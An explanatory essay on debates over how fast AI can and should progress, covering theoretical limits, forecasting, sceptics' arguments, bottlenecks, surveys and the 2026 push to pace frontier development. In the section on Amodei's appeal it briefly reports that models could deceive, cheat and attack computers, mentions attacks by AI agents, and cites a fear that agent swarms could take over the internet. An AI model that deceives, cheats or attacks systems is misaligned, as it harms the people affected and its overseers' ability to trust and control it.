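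Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She needs a program, within a set length, that picks a human response slightly more often than chance would. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and connect it to a more abstract one, Perfect-vs-Chance. There, someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, under assumptions that most experts accept.

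The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human responses.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the whole process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.

Step 4 is easy. On 10,000 fresh examples, a coin-tosser would get about 5,000 right, give or take 50 or so, so a program that got 5,500 right would clearly be better. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

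*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the mistake in step 2. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the strings and labels can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including codes designed to be unbreakable. A method could learn how people behave and still fail on those patterns. If the proof were sound, replacing "human behaviour" with "the ImageNet pictures" would show that no computer could learn to recognise those pictures, but computers have done so since 2012. The same argument would even show that a computer couldn't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

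A defender of the original paper could reply that people can follow any set of instructions, so human behaviour contains every pattern. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. If the data include those written steps, the learner can copy them. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. His rebuttal appeared in the same journal in 2026.

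Even a correct version of the theorem would limit imitation of people more than capability. Dr Ingenia fails if her program doesn't behave like a person, but a program could design a better battery without behaving like one.

A problem can be hopeless in the worst case and easy in practice. Suppose a wedding planner must divide 300 guests among three rooms and keep certain pairs of enemies apart. There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to assign the guests. Deciding whether any of them works is an NP-complete problem, and nobody has a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. But if one guest, Ann, has only two enemies, the planner can leave her until last, because her enemies will occupy two rooms at most. With Ann off the list, another guest may have only two enemies left on it, so he can go second to last, and so on. If the planner can cross everyone off this way, she will finish in an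 afternoon. This method fails for some guest lists, and the worst-case result is about the hardest of them.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that training a network with only three artificial neurons to classify every example correctly is NP-complete. Developers now train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. They use smoother neurons than the ones in the theorem and accept some errors, and their data are nothing like the worst case.

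In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that a natural physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. Anyone who thinks no physical process could do this in a reasonable time has to treat humanity as an almost impossible stroke of luck. This is a good reply to a claim about every physical process, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, since evolution didn't learn from human examples.

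### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Chaos limits prediction even for a forecaster who makes no mistakes, because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes are useful for about ten days. According to *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, 2019), measurements ten times as accurate would add up to five days. If every tenfold improvement added five days, each extra day would need measurements about 1.6 times as accurate (10^(1/5)).

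In the real atmosphere, each further reduction in error probably extends the forecast by less than the one before, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that each tenfold improvement adds half as many days as the previous one.

| Accuracy of measurements | Forecast horizon if each tenfold gain adds 5 days | Horizon if each gain adds half as much as the last |
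|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days | 10 days |
| 10 times better | 15 days | 15 days |
| 100 times better | 20 days | 17.5 days |
| 1,000 times better | 25 days | 18.8 days |
| A million times better | 40 days | 19.8 days |

For the forty-day forecast, a thermometer now accurate to half a degree would have to be accurate to half a millionth of a degree. In the last column, no instrument could extend the forecast horizon past 20 days. Researchers' estimates are closer to that column. Mainz University's *The limits of weather forecasting* reports that cutting errors in the starting conditions by 80 to 90 per cent would gain four or five days and reach the atmosphere's own limit. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, expect about one more week.

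In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) dispute the usual limit of about two weeks on weather prediction. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they repeatedly compared its forecast with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to improve the fit. This reduced the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and in a smaller set of cases the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

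The researchers had to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, so they have shown that very good starting conditions exist, but not how to find them in time for a forecast. When they gave the same conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21 per cent at most, apparently because much of the adjustment had compensated for faults in GraphCast.

AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that tiny errors grow far more slowly in these models than in physics-based simulations. The researchers also trained models to work out past weather from present weather, and one was useful for 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy the necessary information. They traced both results to training data that leave out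 small, fast movements of the air. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while a version that moves an hour at a time behaved more like the real atmosphere but was useful for only two. A long predictability horizon in such a model is therefore weak evidence that the real weather is predictable that far ahead.

The same paper also gives optimists some encouragement. Many experts, including Edward Lorenz, who discovered the butterfly effect, doubted that anyone could forecast well by learning from past weather alone, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. AI models needed only about 40 years of records to beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures, though chaos still limits how far ahead they can forecast.

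An AI system may be able to control something it can't predict. A cyclist doesn't know which way she will wobble a minute from now, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives a similar example in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. When Samuel Langley tried to fly in 1903, he had government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. He designed his aircraft to be stable, and it fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes and built an aircraft that a pilot had to correct constantly. Greater intelligence helps most where such corrections are quick and easy to make.

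### Can present methods learn everything?

Yann LeCun thinks machines can become as intelligent as people, but not by the route most companies have taken. In a 2022 paper he argued that intelligence requires a world model, an internal simulation of what would happen if one took a given action. A toddler who has knocked over enough cups can picture what will happen if she pulls the tablecloth. LeCun thinks systems learn too little of this from text, and he would train them on video instead, having them predict the gist of what comes next rather than every pixel. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He left Meta to found a company that builds world models, and in September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

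Guerzhoy sorted sceptics' arguments about language models by the kind of limit each one implies, and found that a surprising number, including LeCun's, are about learning, although sceptics often sound as if they had found something the models could never do. A large enough network could in principle hold a world model, so the dispute is over whether it would learn one from a feasible amount of data, which experiments can test.

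The 2026 results count partly against LeCun. To earn its scores on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, which is hard to do without some model of how each game works. But those games are simpler than a real kitchen, and no result in mathematics or programming shows that a robot could clear up a kitchen. It is also unclear what would prove LeCun wrong. Today's leading models learn from images and from trial and error as well as text, so if one of them reached human level, he could say that it was no longer just a language model.

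François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience into new skills. By this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence if the learner had unlimited practice. Chollet long argued that language models mostly reuse patterns from their training, but when OpenAI's o3 did well on his first test in December 2024, he called it a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He said AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Astra left fewer such tasks, but people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, and Astra fell well short of that under the standard conditions.

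Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute make a related criticism of the field's belief that, in their words, "Scale is all you need". In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), written with John Krakauer, they distinguish having many capabilities from having intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. Language models seem to do poorly by that standard. A thirteen-year-old has encountered perhaps 100 million words, while Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on hundreds of thousands of times as much text.

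Whether this inefficiency limits what AI can do depends on how much practice a model can get. A company can give a model millions of programming exercises and mark them automatically, so it hardly matters that a student would need only a few hundred. But nobody can give a model millions of attempts at ending a civil war or raising a child. Chollet, Mitchell and Krakauer may be right about how poorly models learn, and this will matter most in fields where experience is scarce.

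### When thinking is not the slow part

Experience is scarce wherever it takes a long time to find out whether an idea worked. Mukunda contrasts programming, mathematics and weather forecasting, where feedback is quick and clear, with curing cancer, where experiments on living bodies can take years. Suppose a trial takes six years and one drug in ten works. A company running one trial at a time would need an average of 60 years to find a working drug. An AI system that raised the success rate to one in two would cut this to 12 years. Even a system that always picked a working drug would need six years, because it would still have to run one trial.

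Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. If an AI system had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have got it only a few days sooner. But regulators and companies had shortened a process that usually takes years, by overlapping the stages of testing and by making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. So institutions can remove some delays if they are willing to pay to do so.

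Hands-on work can also slow progress. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little. The trial used models from mid-2025 and can't show how much later ones would help, but it does show that a model can do well on written questions about laboratory work without making a beginner much better at it.

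Even in software, where feedback is fastest, most of the gain from AI can be lost before it reaches users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raising coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The first two figures would fit together if writing code were about 36 per cent of the work of a release and the rest went no faster, since speeding up that part 2.8-fold gives 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or 1.3 times as many releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only about 56 per cent. The comparison is rough, since some of the extra code may be of little value, but it is consistent with people still having to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it.

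Other projects depend more on physical resources than on ideas. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. If machines had done all the work at Los Alamos for free, the project would have saved about $80 million and still needed $1.6 billion for the plants. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

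The comparison is useful, but thinking's small share of the cost doesn't mean that better thinking had little to offer. The Manhattan Project tried enriching uranium with gas centrifuges but gave up. Later engineers made centrifuges work, using about a fiftieth of the electricity needed for gaseous diffusion, the process for which the project built plants at enormous expense. Better designers might have needed much smaller plants. The cost of the plants depended on the best idea available at the time, and greater intelligence may find a cheaper one.

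### How fast do people adopt what works?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case that society will absorb AI slowly. They accept that AI may be transformative, but in the way electricity was. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan separates three stages: inventors develop a method, such as a language model; companies build products with it, such as an editor that helps write code; and people adopt the products and adapt their work to them. Rapid progress in the first stage doesn't speed up the others equally. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gains came some forty years later, after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind capability in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

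Many readers took up *AI as Normal Technology* after GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra should not change it either. A model that solves open problems in mathematics doesn't refute a claim about how slowly hospitals change. The danger is that nothing would refute that claim for a long time, and they admit that a worldview can seem obviously true to the people who hold it.

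*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but its forecast could still be right. A better objection is that AI spreads differently from electric motors. A factory owner had to buy new machines and rebuild, while a company can switch to a better model in a day and use it to help rewrite software and train staff. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew roughly tenfold between 2024 and 2026, so at least some customers are not waiting decades. AI companies adopt their own tools fastest, and progress in AI research depends on those companies rather than on hospitals.

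Slow adoption also protects people from some harms much better than others. If hospitals and law firms take twenty years to reorganise around AI, doctors and lawyers will have time to adjust. But a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, and that governments should make society more resilient. But a hospital that is slow to adopt new technology may also be slow to adopt these defences.

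### The optimists' own list of limits

Dario Amodei expects enormous benefits from AI, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* he also gave one of the most careful accounts of these limits. He asks how much each extra unit of intelligence would achieve, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, and names several things that could limit it. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some questions need data that nobody has. His example is particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Laws and habits stop people from doing things that would work. The laws of physics can't be broken. He accepts that even a very powerful AI system could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

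Mukunda uses this essay against Amodei's forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and could cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more. But Amodei had already considered the bottlenecks. He thinks they limit progress most at first, and that AI then finds ways around them, for instance by designing experiments that give results sooner. He also argues that a few inventions, such as cheap gene sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drove much of the progress in biology, and that talented researchers could have made many of them earlier. Mukunda thinks the opposite will happen, because AI will solve the problems with quick feedback first, and intelligence will help less with those that remain.

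Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect an effect. Sample-size calculations give this argument some support. Suppose half of all patients with a disease survive for five years, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement at the usual standard of evidence. If a drug raises survival to 52 per cent, they need about 9,800 patients in each group. If it raises survival to 80 per cent, they need about 36. An AI system that designed much better drugs would make trials far smaller and cheaper, and researchers could recruit the patients in weeks instead of years.

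Even with more capable AI, researchers would still have to wait five years to learn which patients in a drug trial survived that long. Regulators can shorten the wait by accepting an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, as they already do for some cancer drugs. Several of those drugs later turned out not to lengthen patients' lives.

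## Who holds these views, and why did some of them ask for a slower pace?

In surveys, most AI researchers doubt that scaling will lead to AGI, while the heads of the leading companies expect very powerful AI within years. The figure that sceptics quote most often comes from a survey for a panel report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). In that survey, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

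The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part in the survey, 67 per cent of them academics and 53 per cent from North America. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about four percentage points, but these people chose whether to answer. The survey question covers every current approach, not only language models, and someone who expects a new method next year could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon. Everyone answered by spring 2025, so the answers don't reflect the results of 2026.

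According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 70 per cent of respondents still opposed halting AGI research until researchers could fully control AGI, though 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered the questions about scaling and a halt, at least 46 per cent doubted scaling and also opposed a halt.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15 per cent of those it had invited. It asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's long-term future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one.

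The forecasts in that survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group answered a similar question about every occupation, and its combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

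The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel more recently, in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. But the institute's definition of AGI is demanding. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that surpassed every mathematician and programmer but not a good head teacher wouldn't count, so a late date doesn't mean the panel expects little from AI before then.

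The public's wish for caution is much clearer. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, though she doesn't name the poll. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even with fewer rules.

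It is harder to tell what these people want to slow down. Rodriguez observes that many imagine someone switching off ChatGPT, while the companies are arguing about whether to train stronger models. A father worried about homework and a translator worried about her job could both answer "too fast" without having any opinion on training runs. The voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 may have been thinking mostly about noise and electricity bills.

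### Speed becomes American policy

Accelerationists gained a powerful ally when Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed him that July. On his first day back in office Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety, and in February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*.

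Congress was less willing. That same month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In August 2025, supporters of lighter rules launched Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

When Trump argues for speed, he talks about China, not about thermodynamics as Beff does. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him as saying in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. This view is a reason to want America ahead, but not to want faster AI everywhere.

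### Why the leaders asked to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it on social media, and Sam Altman told an interviewer the same day that the industry might have to pace AI development. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to reduce them. A critic needs to reject only one of these claims, and Naam, for example, rejects the first.

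Dario Amodei made his own appeal in September. The harm of delay is personal for him, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He had also thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, since nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying AI's dangers on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could learn from them how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment, would greatly reduce the risk.

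He had changed his mind about urgency because of AI's growing part in building its successors and the summer's attacks by AI agents. The attacks made him fear that a stronger swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Business Standard describes how quickly his rivals agreed. Altman accepted the need to "pace the frontier", Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, saw the essay as pointing along the right path. But they had different measures in mind:

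| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among democracies, then an agreement with China |
| Hassabis | An industry body that tests models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if risks became severe |
| Musk | Early access for competitors, so that they can look for dangers in one another's models |
| Altman and Brockman | Limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, adjusted as safety methods improve |
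| Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser | A negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models |

Support also came from people who had never trusted AI companies. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled agents, putting Senator Bernie Sanders and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson on the same side. Much of the left had regarded warnings about superintelligence as marketing, and Sun thinks Sanders did more than anyone to persuade it that the danger was real.

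### Who opposed them?

Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and wrote that only China was happy about it. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. David Sacks, an investor whom Trump chose as his AI adviser in 2024, also replied to Amodei. His reply raised the questions of whether product liability law would be enough to keep companies careful and how many cancer cures might be lost to an 18-month pause.

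Trump's actions were less one-sided. In late September he agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and leading companies signed a White House accord, though neither agreement committed anyone to a slower pace. Amodei notes that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had been at odds with Amodei for longer. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that he told lawmakers in December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition". He wants American companies to publish open models, which anyone can download and adapt, so that a handful of firms don't control the technology. He also asks for rigorous evaluation and safeguards.

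Smaller companies had a different objection, that a slowdown would favor the market leaders. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. He puts his institute about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever had the best model when it began. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, makes the same complaint about a slowdown that companies arrange privately. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that the firms left behind would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

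Whether Bellamy is right depends on who has to slow down. If everyone stops, his institute stays six months behind. If only the leaders slow down, to half speed for a year, they make six months' worth of progress while his institute makes twelve, and the gap closes. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of Bellamy's complaint. But people concerned about China worry about the same effect, since a Chinese company six months behind would catch up just as fast.

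Four people who pay for AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would delay improvements to subscriptions the plaintiffs had already bought. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and wanted the government to let companies agree on limits without breaking competition law.

Another objection is that nobody could enforce a speed limit. As The New Indian Express points out, satellites could count missiles, so the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit them. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The evaluators inside each company are supposed to solve this, but China would have to admit them too.

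It is also unclear what they should measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI suggested using the perplexity of its base models. But Kaplan pointed out in his 2026 reply to OpenAI that this figure does not reflect any gains from reinforcement learning.

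### What the companies had done by December

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety work fell behind. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

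Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. Amodei proposes a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model and let a qualified agency extend it. If a company produced a new model every 90 days and couldn't start on the next one until the wait was over, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 13 per cent, and a 90-day wait would halve its speed. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using older models in the meantime.

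Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours later. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control. The company also disclosed that it had lost ground to competitors because of its pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its strongest models. Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future just over a year earlier.

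People who want more restraint were not satisfied. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes careful companies can build AI safely. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. He welcomes the embedded evaluators but says companies have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

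Rodriguez doubts that voluntary measures can last. Every week a company holds back, it may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei now agrees that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, so he wants a law. He may find Congress more receptive after January, when Democrats take control of it, as WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) notes.

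### Can an accelerationist want a slower pace?

In September 2026 the writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, an essay whose title joins the two positions. The essay uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a military saying about how rushing causes mistakes.

The motto makes sense if an accident could delay AI by more than caution would. Gene therapy had a setback of this kind after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in an American trial in 1999. Suppose racing ahead brings a 20 per cent chance of an AI disaster, after which governments ban the training of stronger models for ten years. The average delay is then two years. If six months of pacing cut the chance of disaster to 10 per cent, the average delay would be a year and a half, including those six months. In that case, an accelerationist who cared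 only about getting powerful AI soon should choose to slow down.

If the ban lasted three years, however, the accelerationist should race, because racing would then cause an average delay of 0.6 years and pacing 0.8. Andreessen could also deny that pacing reduces the chance of an accident at all. But these are disagreements about probabilities, and a person can change her mind about them without giving up her hopes for technology. Accelerationism therefore doesn't determine whether someone should oppose pacing in a given year. No survey has measured how many accelerationists would accept such a trade.

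### What explains who believes what?

One explanation is that people expect different things from AI. Mowshowitz's *The Three AI Pills* claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what it will be able to do. His *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that the letter's opponents want fast progress, but the fast progress they imagine is much slower than what its supporters imagine. LeCun fits this pattern, as do the many researchers in the AAAI survey who doubted scaling and saw no need for a halt. Beff doesn't fit it, because he expects machines to surpass humanity and wants that to happen sooner. Bostrom doesn't fit it either, because his model can favour moving quickly on the grounds that superintelligence could do so much.

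Commercial interest predicts many of the positions in the debate. Companies that trail the leaders fear a freeze, and Nvidia sells chips that a slower industry might not need. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's timing also invites suspicion, because it announced its delay less than two weeks after raising $81.3 billion in a share sale.

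This explanation is weak because it can fit almost anything. If Anthropic had rushed ahead after selling its shares, critics would have blamed its new investors, and when it slowed down, they could say it was protecting its lead. Some cases count against the explanation. SpaceXAI trails OpenAI and Anthropic, yet Musk supported pacing. Anthropic also stood to lose customers by delaying its next model, although outsiders have only the company's word for how much the delay cost.

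Inside knowledge explains the timing better than commercial motives do. Amodei also had commercial reasons to hold back competitors in 2023, but he called for a slowdown only after he had seen models begin to speed up research. METR, which doesn't sell models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and also concluded that progress had accelerated. Two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, gave public warnings when they left, so they had less to gain from promoting the company.

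But people who work at AI companies were unusual before they had any inside knowledge. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so they probably already worried about AI. Similarly, the more than 1,300 signatures on the July letter show that concern is common inside the companies, but not whether inside knowledge caused it or what the employees who didn't sign believe.

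Professional identity is a plausible explanation, but there is little evidence for it. Researchers have a reason to favour the method they have spent their careers on, which could lead academics who work on rival methods to doubt scaling and engineers who work on large models to believe in it. Two thirds of the AAAI respondents were academics and only 19 per cent worked for companies, so the overall figure may reflect whom the survey reached. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that about 60 per cent of American AI experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private companies. This could be because employers shape opinions or because people choose employers they already trust. To find out which, someone would have to follow the same researchers as they change jobs, and no such study exists.

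National rivalry shapes the arguments that politicians use, but it doesn't lead them all to the same policy. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that "Losing this race is not an option" (full exchange in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Huang, who was there to answer questions about smuggled Nvidia chips, criticises some of the controls meant to do that. Amodei supports tighter controls and believes they would give American companies time to slow down. Rice also wants America to win, but only "provided that the race can be won safely", and she would start by negotiating with China.
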